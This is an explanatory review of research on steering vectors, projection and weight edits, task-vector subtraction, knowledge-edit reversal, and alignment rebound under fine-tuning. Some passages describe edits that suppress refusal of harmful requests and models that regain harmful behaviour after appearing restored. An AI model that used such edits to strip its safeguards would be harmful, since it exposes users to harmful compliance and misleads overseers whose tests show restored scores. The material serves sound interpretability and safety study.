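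Steering regular and inverted heads with the same sign makes their effects partly cancel. If each head responds symmetrically, the total effect is also symmetric, but weaker in both directions. Flipping the sign for the inverted heads can therefore strengthen steering without removing an asymmetry between directions.

### A nearly symmetric result

Steering isn't always asymmetric. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy and openness, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Vectors that increased compliance when added generally reduced it when subtracted, and vice versa. The researchers describe this reversal as approximately symmetric.

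The study compared changes in percentage points and didn't test whether the opposite changes were equal. The baselines also varied between models and types of attack, and some of the larger models changed more in one direction than the other. The result is good evidence that reversing a vector usually reverses its effect on safety, but weaker evidence that the two effects are the same size.

### What could cause the remaining asymmetry

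Subtracting a vector may not produce the opposite of the trait. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts, a vector built by contrasting a trait with a mixture of other behaviours has no single behaviour at its negative end. A researcher can check this by building two vectors from a neutral set of examples, one towards the trait and one towards its supposed opposite. If their cosine similarity is close to −1, the two behaviours lie in opposite directions. This explanation fits language poorly, because each of Srivastav's directions ran between two specific languages and the asymmetry remained.

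A vector may also mix several traits. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* suggests that such overlap is one cause of side effects, and Li and colleagues provide direct evidence of it. Their sycophancy vectors pointed partly away from the refusal direction. Removing the part of each vector that lay along that direction reduced its effect on harmful compliance, by roughly 15–25% in most of the models.

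Mixing traits makes steering asymmetric if one of them has room to move only one way, but not if they all respond equally in both directions. Suppose a model never refuses harmless questions, but subtracting a sycophancy vector makes it refuse some. If the judge counts a refusal as an answer without flattery, the sycophancy score falls further than it should. Adding the vector has no matching effect, because there are no refusals to remove. Scoring refusals separately would reveal this.

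Differences between questions can have a similar effect, even when each question responds symmetrically in log-odds. In this invented example, half the questions move in the intended direction and half move the wrong way, by the same amount:

| Questions | Baseline | After +α | After −α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move as intended | 50.0% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Move the wrong way | 88.1% | 50.0% | 98.2% |
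| Average | 69.0% | 69.0% | 55.1% |

Steering changes every question's log-odds by 2, up for half the questions and down for the other half, so the average log-odds stay the same. But the average rate falls by 14 points when the vector is subtracted and doesn't change when it is added. Half the questions move the wrong way in both cases, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the rate alone that the vector works in just one direction.

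### Training a vector to work both ways

The usual difference-of-means method computes a vector without checking what subtracting it does. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) instead trains the vector with both signs, using pairs of answers in which one shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. Each training step adds or subtracts the vector at random, then adjusts it so that adding it favours the first answer and subtracting it favours the second. The model's weights stay fixed. Braun and colleagues mention BiPO but didn't test it.

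Let R(+1) and R(−1) be the changes in the log-odds of the first answer over the second when one adds or subtracts the vector. Counting both signs, the quantity that training minimises for each pair of answers is

loss = −ln σ(βR(+1)) − ln σ(−βR(−1))

where β is a positive constant. In terms of the odd part O and the even part E, this is

loss = −ln σ(β(O + E)) − ln σ(β(O − E)).

For a given odd part O, the loss is lowest when E is zero, so training favours vectors that work equally well in both directions. For example, when O is 2 and β is 1, the loss is 0.50 for effects of +3.5 and −0.5, but 0.25 for effects of +2 and −2.

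Training can reduce the even part without weakening the odd part because they depend on the vector in different ways. For small α, the response is approximately

R(α) = α(g·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv)

where g is the slope of the log-odds with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Training can look for a vector that keeps g·v large while making vᵀHv small. But g and H differ between questions, so a single vector can do this well only if the questions have enough in common.

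This makes two-way training a useful test of where an asymmetry comes from. A researcher would train the vector on one set of questions, then test it and a difference-of-means vector of the same length on new questions with neutral baselines. If only the difference-of-means vector is asymmetric, the asymmetry comes from how that vector was built. If both vectors are asymmetric, the network may be easier to move in one direction at that layer, or the questions may differ too much for one vector to work for all of them.

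Training a separate vector for each direction would help distinguish these cases. If the two vectors are equally effective at the same length but don't point in opposite directions, the model can move equally far both ways, and subtracting a single vector is the wrong way to steer it in the reverse direction. If one vector is much weaker than the other, the asymmetry is more likely to be in the model.

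Two-way training could also be a practical remedy, but its loss barely penalises an asymmetry once both effects are large. Because the loss is based on the probabilities of prepared answers, a vector that is symmetric by that measure could still have uneven effects on free text, where refusals and broken output also affect the score. Two separately trained vectors may be simpler for someone who only needs each direction to work.

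## Does the opposite edit undo an edit?

A researcher with a steering vector for each direction can push a model either way from its normal state. Undoing an edit is a different task because it starts from the edited model. Steering from the normal state can work much better in one direction than the other and still be perfectly reversible.

### Three meanings of reversal

Response brevity is a useful example because it is easy to measure. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, amplified a brevity direction in the weights of five chat models. The average length of a short summary fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. "Reversing" this edit could mean any of the following:

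- **Restoring the computation:** every input again gives the same activations and output probabilities as before the edit.
- **Restoring the score:** the average length returns to 107.8 tokens, by whatever means.
- **Passing the baseline:** answers become longer than 107.8 tokens.

Restoring a model's original computation also restores its score, but a model can return to its old average answer length by writing some answers longer than before and others shorter. Two models can also reach a similar score through different changes to the same weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) compares two repairs of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The first, from an earlier study, subtracted an internal direction from the outputs of layers 15 and 19. Kundu's repair rescaled the final normalisation and adjusted the logits of two tokens. The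 repaired models scored 67.1% and 68.2% respectively on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but 62.3% and 54.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

### Adding a vector and then subtracting it

Suppose a researcher adds αv to the residual stream and then subtracts it at the same layer and the same tokens, before any other part of the network reads the result:

(h + αv) − αv = h.

The later layers receive h, so they compute what they would have computed without steering, however nonlinear they are. On the dose-response curve, the model has gone from M(α) back to M(0). Any asymmetry around the baseline also depends on M(−α), which plays no part in the cancellation. These invented figures illustrate this:

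| Total push | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| +α | 61 |
| 0 | 108 |
| −α | 115 |

Adding αv to the baseline model shortens answers by 47 tokens, while subtracting it lengthens them by only 7. But subtracting αv from the steered model, whose answers start at 61 tokens, lengthens them by 47, back to the baseline length. The nearly symmetric results that Li and colleagues reported for harmful compliance also come from steering the baseline model, so they provide little evidence about undoing an edit.

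Adding an edit and then subtracting it can leave a small rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.3 + 100 becomes 100.5, the nearest available value, and subtracting 100 then gives 0.5 instead of 0.3. Switching the steering off instead avoids this error.

Cancellation isn't guaranteed when the two edits are at different layers. With the earlier formula for a layer, hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + F(hₖ), adding αv before the layer and subtracting it afterwards gives

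hₖ + F(hₖ + αv)

instead of hₖ + F(hₖ). The error is F(hₖ + αv) − F(hₖ), the change that the push caused in the layer's own update. If F were linear, this error would be the same for every input, and one more fixed vector could remove it. A nonlinear F makes it vary. For example, let h be a single number and F(h) = max(0, h). Adding 2 before the layer and subtracting 2 afterwards leaves an error of 0 when h = −3, 1 when h = −1 and 2 when h = 1, so no fixed correction works for all three.

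Edits with opposite meanings may not produce opposite vectors. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) shortened Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning with a vector built from text descriptions of the model's activations. Vitenko edited the descriptions to predict the next step of a solution instead of a doubt about it. Subtracting this vector made the model express more doubts, but a second vector, built from descriptions edited to predict a doubt, did not.

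### Undoing a weight change with an activation edit

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, found that steering can reproduce small weight changes to a first approximation if it is applied at a suitable point. But fine-tuning part of a layer can change what that part adds to the residual stream without changing the existing stream, whereas steering after the layer acts on the sum of the two. Adila and colleagues' trained steering still came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, so the two methods can score similarly without performing the same computation.

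Removing a direction that fine-tuning has strengthened may also leave much of the behaviour intact. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data. In one fine-tuned model, 21% of answers were misaligned, and removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 10%.

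### Text written under steering

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a brevity vector makes the model begin its answer with "In short", those words remain in the context after the steering stops.

The steered tokens can also leave altered entries in the key-value cache. The cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) changed the cached keys and values once, at one position in the prompt, before the model wrote its answer. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%, although accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly.

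Ordinary steering vectors can have lasting effects too. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models on five tasks over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering this span, sometimes just one token, often produced much of the effect of steering the whole answer. It could also control the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of unsteered reasoning.

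Getting back the original answer requires deleting the steered text, rebuilding the cache from the prompt and generating again, with the same random seed if the model samples its tokens. Rebuilding the cache without deleting the text would remove the altered entries, but the steered words would still influence the rest of the answer. Subtracting the vector for the rest of the answer might restore the average length but wouldn't restore the original wording.

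### Projection edits

If a direction d has length 1 and c is the activation's component along it, a projection edit that removes a fraction a of that component gives

h′ = h − a·d(dᵀh)

where dᵀh is c. The component becomes (1 − a)c, and everything perpendicular to d stays the same. Amplifying the result by the same fraction gives

(1 + a)(1 − a)c = (1 − a²)c.

Suppose a developer halves the brevity component to make a terse model write more, then changes their mind and adds back half of what is there. The component is now 75% of its original size, because the second edit took half of a smaller number. Exact reversal needs an amplification b for which (1 + b)(1 − a) = 1, so

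b = a/(1 − a).

| Fraction removed (a) | Component left | After amplifying by a | Amplification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 96% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 9.75% | 19 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | None works |

At a = 0.95, exact reversal multiplies the component by 20, along with any rounding error in it. At a = 1, activations that differed only along d become identical, so no linear edit can recover the lost component from the output alone. Other features that tend to accompany brevity might allow a good estimate of it, but not an exact one.

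Glass and colleagues' brevity edit started by amplifying a component. If the amplification increases the component by a fraction a, removing the same fraction afterwards would again leave 1 − a² of the original. Undoing the amplification exactly requires removing a/(1 + a) of the amplified component, which is one third when a = 0.5.

They built such edits into every matrix that writes to the residual stream. For a matrix W, partial removal gives W′ = W − a·d(dᵀW). If a is below 1, amplifying W′ along d with coefficient a/(1 − a) restores W. This works despite the nonlinear steps between layers because it restores each matrix separately. Correcting only the final activations would not work in general, for the same reason that subtracting a vector at a different layer doesn't.

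The formulas for vectors and projections are special cases of one rule. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use steering that both scales and shifts the activation, which we can write as

h → (I + αA)h + αu

where I is the identity matrix, A is a fixed matrix and u is a fixed vector. Applying this with α and then with −α gives

h − α²A(Ah + u).

If A is zero, the edit only adds a vector, and the error disappears. For a projection edit, u is zero and the error is a²c along d, as before. So reversing the sign of α doesn't generally undo the edit, even at the same site.

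### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Fine-tuning can be undone by subtraction, just as adding a single vector can, even if it changes billions of weights. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. Their difference, τ = θ₁ − θ₀, is often called a task vector. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines negation as θ₁ − τ, which equals θ₀, so subtracting the recorded difference restores the original computation, apart from rounding.

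*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced task vectors, used subtraction to make a model's output less toxic than it was originally. It took the change in weights produced by training on toxic text (τ) and subtracted it from the original model's weights (θ₀), which reduced toxicity with little change in fluency. Asymmetry matters here because the resulting model, θ₀ − τ, may never have existed before.

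Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested both signs by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that showed high or low levels of a personality trait. A GPT model scored its interview answers from 1 to 5. The results for the vector from low-agreeableness training were:

| Weights | Agreeableness score |
|---|---|
| θ₀ + τ | 1.33 |
| θ₀ | 4.24 |
| θ₀ − τ | 3.60 |

Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model would restore the original weights and raise the score by 2.91. Subtracting it from the original model should have made the model more agreeable, but it lowered the score by 0.64. Sun and colleagues report scores below the baseline for all five traits after subtracting low-trait vectors, although they write that the subtraction raised the scores. A ceiling on the scores can't explain these drops. The answers included disclaimers that AI has no feelings, and the researchers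 suggest that subtraction also removed some general conversational ability common to all the vectors.

### Estimated differences

When the exact difference is unavailable or includes changes worth keeping, researchers may estimate the unwanted part by training another model. In an invented example with a single weight that starts at 0, training on task A alone moves it to 4, training on task B alone moves it to 2, and training on both moves it to 3.

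| Method | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Subtract the recorded difference for joint training | 0 |
| Train again from the start on B alone | 2 |
| Subtract A's separately trained difference from the joint model | −1 |

Subtracting the recorded difference also undoes what the model learned from B. Subtracting the difference from training on A alone overshoots, because joint training didn't move the weight by A's full 4 units. *Unmerge* (2026) treats a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal, and estimates a difference that should bring the existing model close to that ideal.

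A cheaper recipe appears in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025). It trains the model further on the unwanted data, producing weights θ₂, and then subtracts the additional change:

θ₁ − (θ₂ − θ₁).

This moves the model back along the path of the new training, which may differ from the path of the original training. The paper finds that unlearning methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model's other abilities.

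*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes subtraction as a way to remove a behaviour without collecting examples of its opposite. Experiments on image models show that subtraction can also harm other tasks. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) subtracted task differences from such models. When the difference came from another model, full-strength subtraction cut accuracy on the target task by 35.2 points and on two control tasks by 4.5 and 6.7. Half-strength subtraction cut them by 23.0, 1.0 and 1.7 points. A difference from the same model removed as much of the target task with about half the damage to the controls.

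*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) subtracted robot skills using differences from separately trained experts. It chose the smallest multiplier that reduced success at the target skill to 0%. This is a behavioural goal, and a robot that meets it may still differ from one that never learned the skill.

### Reversal without a record

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a model's weights, such as who is chancellor of Germany. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse such edits using only the edited model. They split the edited matrix into components ordered by size and deleted the largest ones, where they expected to find the edit. At the best setting for each model, this recovered the original next token for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. Llama 3 still gave the edited answer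 6% of the time, so about 14% of the time it gave neither answer.

Editing the facts back is no more certain to work. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, changed 100 facts and then tried to restore 50 of them. They compared editing the facts back with their own method, which shrinks selected parts of the largest components. These are the results for two combinations of model and original editing method on one dataset:

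| Model and original editing method | Reversal method | Restored facts matching the original model | Other edits left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | Editing back | 85% | 85% |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | Shrinking components | 96% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | Editing back | 59% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | Shrinking components | 59% | 55% |

Neither method had access to the original answers, so both targeted an approximation made by deleting the largest components. A record of those answers would have been a better target, but only the original weights or the exact edit would guarantee restoring the rest of the model to its earlier state.

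### What to store for a reliable rollback

The simplest record for undoing an edit is a copy of the original weights, with a checksum to confirm that the restored file is identical. A projection edit needs a much smaller record. It subtracts a·d(dᵀW) from each matrix W, so storing a, d and the row dᵀW is enough to restore W apart from rounding, even at a = 1. For a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, that takes about 18,000 numbers instead of 59 million. For fine-tuning, the record is the full weight difference, saved precisely enough to avoid rounding errors.

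The record must also include the edit's location. In Zhu and Khalili's method, steering after a matrix W changes it to (I + αA)W, while steering before it gives W(I + αA), which is usually a different matrix. The edit's strength can also vary by location, as it did between layers in Glass and colleagues' brevity edits.

The order in which several edits are undone can matter. Suppose a developer halves the component of an activation along one direction and then along another at 45° to it. Undoing the second edit first restores the activation exactly, but undoing the edits in the order they were made turns an original activation of (1, 0) into about (1.06, 0.19). Recorded weight differences can be subtracted in any order because they add up. However, if later training started from the edited weights, subtracting only the earlier difference creates a combination that nobody has tested.

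Restoring the weights doesn't clear the text and cached activations of conversations already in progress, so those conversations also have to restart from a point before the edit.

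## Does further training restore the earlier model?

Developers often keep training a model after editing it, whether or not they want to undo the edit. This training can restore the old behaviour without restoring the old weights.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

Glass and colleagues tested how well edits persist through ordinary training. They edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the brevity edit and another that suppressed refusal of harmful requests. They then trained all the weights further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned to imitate 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models wrote their own answers, and a separate reward model scored them.

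The researchers measured refusal on 100 harmful requests, and answer length on 300 prompts that asked for a brief summary. The share of an edit's effect that survives is

(original − after training)/(original − edited).

At 0% the behaviour is back where it started, and above 100% the training has strengthened the edit's effect.

| Model | Refusal edit, SFT | Refusal edit, RLHF | Brevity edit, SFT | Brevity edit, RLHF |
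|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Mean | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

SFT removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, and RLHF removed 2%. The edit had cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The rate rose to 61% after SFT but only to 7% after RLHF. The average answer length was 60.7 tokens just after the edit, 68.6 after SFT and 59.4 after RLHF.

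The 73% average for brevity describes none of the models well. After SFT, the effect stayed the same or grew in the three Llama models and disappeared in SOLAR. Qwen kept only 29% of it, but the loss was small in absolute terms. Its answers were already so short that the edit removed only 14 tokens, and SFT added back 10.

SFT and RLHF used different data, so these results don't show that RLHF preserves edits better. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers (roughly 260) were explicit refusals, so SFT trained the models directly to refuse. RLHF used only prompts and encouraged refusal by giving harmful answers low scores. SFT also had ten times the learning rate and more than twice as many steps. The two edits targeted different behaviours, and the SFT data contained refusals but little that encouraged long answers, so the results also don't show that suppressing a behaviour is less durable than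 amplifying one. Glass and colleagues suspect that this imbalance in the data explains the difference, but they didn't test this by varying the number of refusals.

How much of an edit appears to survive further training also depends on the comparison. When the researchers gave the same SFT to an unedited copy of SOLAR, its refusal rate rose from 60% to 79%. The edited copy reached 62%, close to the original 60% but 17 points below the unedited copy after the same training. When the target behaviour was brevity, RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers to 95.9 tokens on average, so the gap between edited and unedited models narrowed from 47.1 tokens to 36.5, even though the table shows full preservation.

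### Behaviour can return without the weights

If SFT had restored refusal by undoing the edit, the edited weights should have moved back towards their original values. Let E be the change that the edit made to the weights and U the change made by later training. The share of the edit that training reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. If training exactly undid the edit, U would be −E and the share would be 100%. In the 20 runs it averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

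Further training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but the change was nearly perpendicular to the pattern the edit had altered.

A model's score can recover without its weights returning to their original values. In an invented example, a model scores an input (x₁, x₂) as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (3, 1). An edit changes them to (0, 1), and later training changes them to (0, 4).

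| Input | Original score | After the edit | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the test contains only the input in the top row, the model looks fully restored, even though training reversed none of the edit. The edit still affects the model's behaviour on the other inputs.

Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the real models recovered. They suggest that the models may have reused refusal mechanisms that the edit left intact. If so, applying the same steering again might no longer work, but they didn't test this. They also measured only the two kinds of weight matrix that held the edit, so the reversal measure would miss any changes elsewhere that compensated for it.

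### Rebound and driving forces

A theory of how fast alignment changes during SFT comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Let S be the probability that the model's answer is aligned, by whatever standard a judge applies. In the simplest version, each answer is a single token, and training on one token doesn't directly change the logits of others. A small training step then changes S by about

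ΔS = η·S(1 − S)·(D + B)

where η is the learning rate, D is the driving force and B is the rebound force. The factor S(1 − S), the chance of an aligned answer times the chance of a non-aligned one, is the same factor that flattens a logistic curve near its ends.

The driving force depends on the training data. If pᵢ is the share of token i in the data, aᵢ its probability among the model's aligned answers and nᵢ its probability among the non-aligned ones, then

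D = Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − nᵢ).

It is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers:

B = −S·Σaᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σnᵢ².

The sums of squares measure how narrow each kind of answer is. A model that always refuses with the same token has Σaᵢ² = 1, while one that spreads its aligned answers evenly over ten tokens has 0.1. In this invented example, the non-aligned answers always cover ten tokens equally:

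| Aligned share S | Tokens used for aligned answers | Rebound force B | S(1 − S)·B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | −0.098 | −0.001 |
| 90% | 10 | −0.08 | −0.007 |
| 90% | 1 | −0.89 | −0.080 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | +0.08 | +0.007 |

The force lowers alignment in a mostly aligned model and raises it in a mostly misaligned one, and narrow answers make the force much stronger. But a more aligned model doesn't always lose alignment faster. The model at 99% changes more slowly than the one at 90% because S(1 − S) is so small at 99%.

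Despite its name, the rebound force doesn't depend on how an earlier model behaved. If the training data match the model's current answers exactly, D equals −B and S doesn't change. If the data resemble both kinds of answer equally, S would settle where the two parts of B cancel, whatever the model did before. That point is 50% when both kinds are equally narrow. The formula alone therefore doesn't predict a return to the original behaviour.

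For longer answers, the full theorem adds up these effects over all token positions. It assumes that training on one text continues to affect another in roughly the same way, which is plausible only for limited fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces in real models, so they checked whether training behaved as the theory predicts. They trained base models, which have had no alignment training, first towards safe answers and then towards unsafe ones. The safety rate quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Models first trained on harmful advice recovered just as quickly when retrained on good advice.

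They also varied how narrow the safe answers were, from one fixed refusal sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Among models that started at the same safety rate, those trained on narrower answers lost safety faster, even when the second stage used instructions unrelated to safety. This supports the prediction about narrowness, although a fixed sentence also differs from a full answer in length and content.

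### Traces at matched scores

To look for differences that a restored score doesn't show, Huang and colleagues chose the point in the second stage where the score was closest to its original value. They required a match within half a percentage point for safety and for positive sentiment in film reviews, and within 3 points for misalignment, where they had only 44 prompts.

At these points they measured how well Gemma-2-2B still predicted the first-stage text. The table shows the average log-probability per token over three runs. Values closer to zero mean better prediction.

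| First-stage steps | Safe answers | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.380 | −2.990 | −3.037 | −2.326 |
| 128 | −1.148 | −2.882 | −2.919 | −2.164 |
| 256 | −1.106 | −2.875 | −2.914 | −2.188 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.869 | −2.909 | −2.100 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.863 | −2.902 | −2.143 |

Further training never returned token probabilities to their original level. For safe answers, the typical probability of each token was 25% in the original model and 35% in the model with the longest first stage of training, although both gave safe answers equally often. The remaining difference grew with every increase in first-stage training, except for harmful advice, where the results were noisier.

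The jump between 0 and 128 steps is hard to interpret, because the zero-step model had no second stage either. Training on negative reviews teaches a model about film reviews in general, so it could improve the prediction of positive ones too. The growth from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence of a lasting trace, but a longer first stage may have needed a longer second stage to cancel it, which would have exposed the model to more related text.

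In a third stage, the researchers repeated the first-stage training from the matched points. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster in all four tasks. The researchers attribute this to a change in the mix of answers within the aligned and non-aligned groups, which can alter the driving force without altering S. The safety concern is that a model could learn harmful behaviour, pass its tests after retraining, and then relapse within a few steps of harmful training.

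### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that aligned models rebound. They call the tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that behaviour faster under opposite training.

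Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program, since better prediction allows shorter encoding. Suppose a model is trained on a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and then a little new data. Under assumptions about how the probabilities of texts are distributed, the new data worsen the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set worsens about 10,000 times as much. They compare this to springs in series, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

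The theorem describes a model that fits all the datasets together, so their order makes no difference, whereas real fine-tuning is sequential. The theorem can explain why a small dataset has a weak influence on a model, but not why two models with the same score and different training histories relearn at different speeds.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected its answers at each. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier answers were easier to predict.

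The rebound test provides stronger evidence. Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples had higher scores before the negative training but lower scores after it. A ceiling on scores could distort how far the higher-scoring models appeared to fall, but it couldn't reverse the models' order. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

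Huang and colleagues also found that opposite training works quickly, but in their results not everything goes back. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain the traces they found at matched scores. Using opposite data is also a problem in both studies, because training on unsafe answers should lower safety even if nothing pulls the model towards its past.

Harmless data offer a cleaner test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples, chosen by how strongly each would change the weights (its gradient). They then used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare each fine-tuned model with its pretrained and aligned versions.

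| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions. But Llama was still much closer to its aligned version, so it had moved part of the way back at most. The gradients gave only weak evidence that training pushes the weights back towards their pretrained values. In one part of Qwen's last layer, their similarity to the direction back to the pretrained weights was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. The middle layers showed no difference.

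### How long traces last

Behaviour can also change long before the knowledge behind it does. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they generated, but could still interpret them in a prompt. They lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

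Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time needed to suppress the behaviour but quadrupled the time before the internal representations faded. The researchers attribute the slow fading to random drift that accumulates over many updates. A model trained on two languages and then on only one showed a similar delay.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a longer first stage left a larger trace. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the trace should fade if the second stage continues for long enough. Huang and colleagues matched the scores as soon as they returned to baseline, and so may have measured the trace near its strongest.

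Other studies use different methods to find what remains of the earlier model. According to *Representational Inertia* (2026), giving a fine-tuned model its predecessor's activations at an intermediate layer can bring back the predecessor's behaviour. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that further training recovered forgotten knowledge, but storing the weights at lower precision didn't.

Facts that a model has mostly forgotten can leave a trace, but the trace may be small. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a model relearned such facts faster than it learned new ones, but the advantage peaked after about two updates and had nearly gone by the sixteenth. Overall, this advantage saved less than one training step.

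### Over-long answers

Further training may also reverse a change in one direction more easily than a change in the other. In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B: one to give ordinary answers, one to avoid saying too little, and one to give the minimum. Han then trained each version further and measured the length of its answers, in Chinese characters, when it was prompted not to go on too long. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

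| First version | Later training | Change when asked not to ramble | Change when asked to stay within the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Towards fuller answers | +68.6 (52.2 to 85.2) | +75.3 (55.1 to 96.9) |
| Fuller | Towards minimal answers | −19.5 (−30.1 to −10.4) | −27.4 (−41.4 to −15.9) |
| Minimal | Towards ordinary answers | +5.8 (−13.9 to 33.8) | −5.6 (−16.4 to 4.8) |

Later training lengthened ordinary answers much more clearly than it restored fuller answers to ordinary length. Part of this difference comes from measuring length in characters, because ordinary answers were only 22 to 23 characters long and had far more room to grow than to shrink. The difference is smaller, but still present, when the changes are measured as ratios. Later training made ordinary answers about four times as long, and cut fuller answers to between a third and two fifths of their length.

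Neither attempt at reversal cleanly restored the ordinary model. The fuller version ended at 13 to 14 characters, well below the ordinary length, because its later training aimed for minimal answers. The minimal version was a poor starting point for the opposite test because its answers to these prompts were about five characters longer than the ordinary version's, so recovery meant shortening them. After further training, they were shorter with one prompt and longer with the other, and the intervals for both changes include zero.

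The comparison has other weaknesses. The amplification used supervised training, while both reversals used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When Han amplified long answers with preference training instead, they grew by only 25 to 28 characters. The target answers also differed in length from the start, and each later stage had only 12 test prompts per condition. In a second model family, SmolLM2, the same later supervised training hardly changed answer length under these prompts, while preference training still shortened the fuller answers. So the experiment doesn't establish that amplifying is generally easier than reversing.

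### Path dependence is not a ceiling

Training is path-dependent when the final model depends on the order or history of training, not only on the data and settings used at the end. This can happen even when the scale has no limit. One reason is that the size of each training step, like that of each projection edit, depends on the current model, so a step and its opposite may not cancel exactly.

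Order matters for a related reason. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, calculated the difference between training on source A and then B, and training on B and then A. For one small step on each, the difference in the weights is approximately

η²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B)

where g is the gradient for each source and H describes how that gradient changes with the weights. The two orders use the same data but leave different weights. Sweeney found that the trace of the order weakens with further training.

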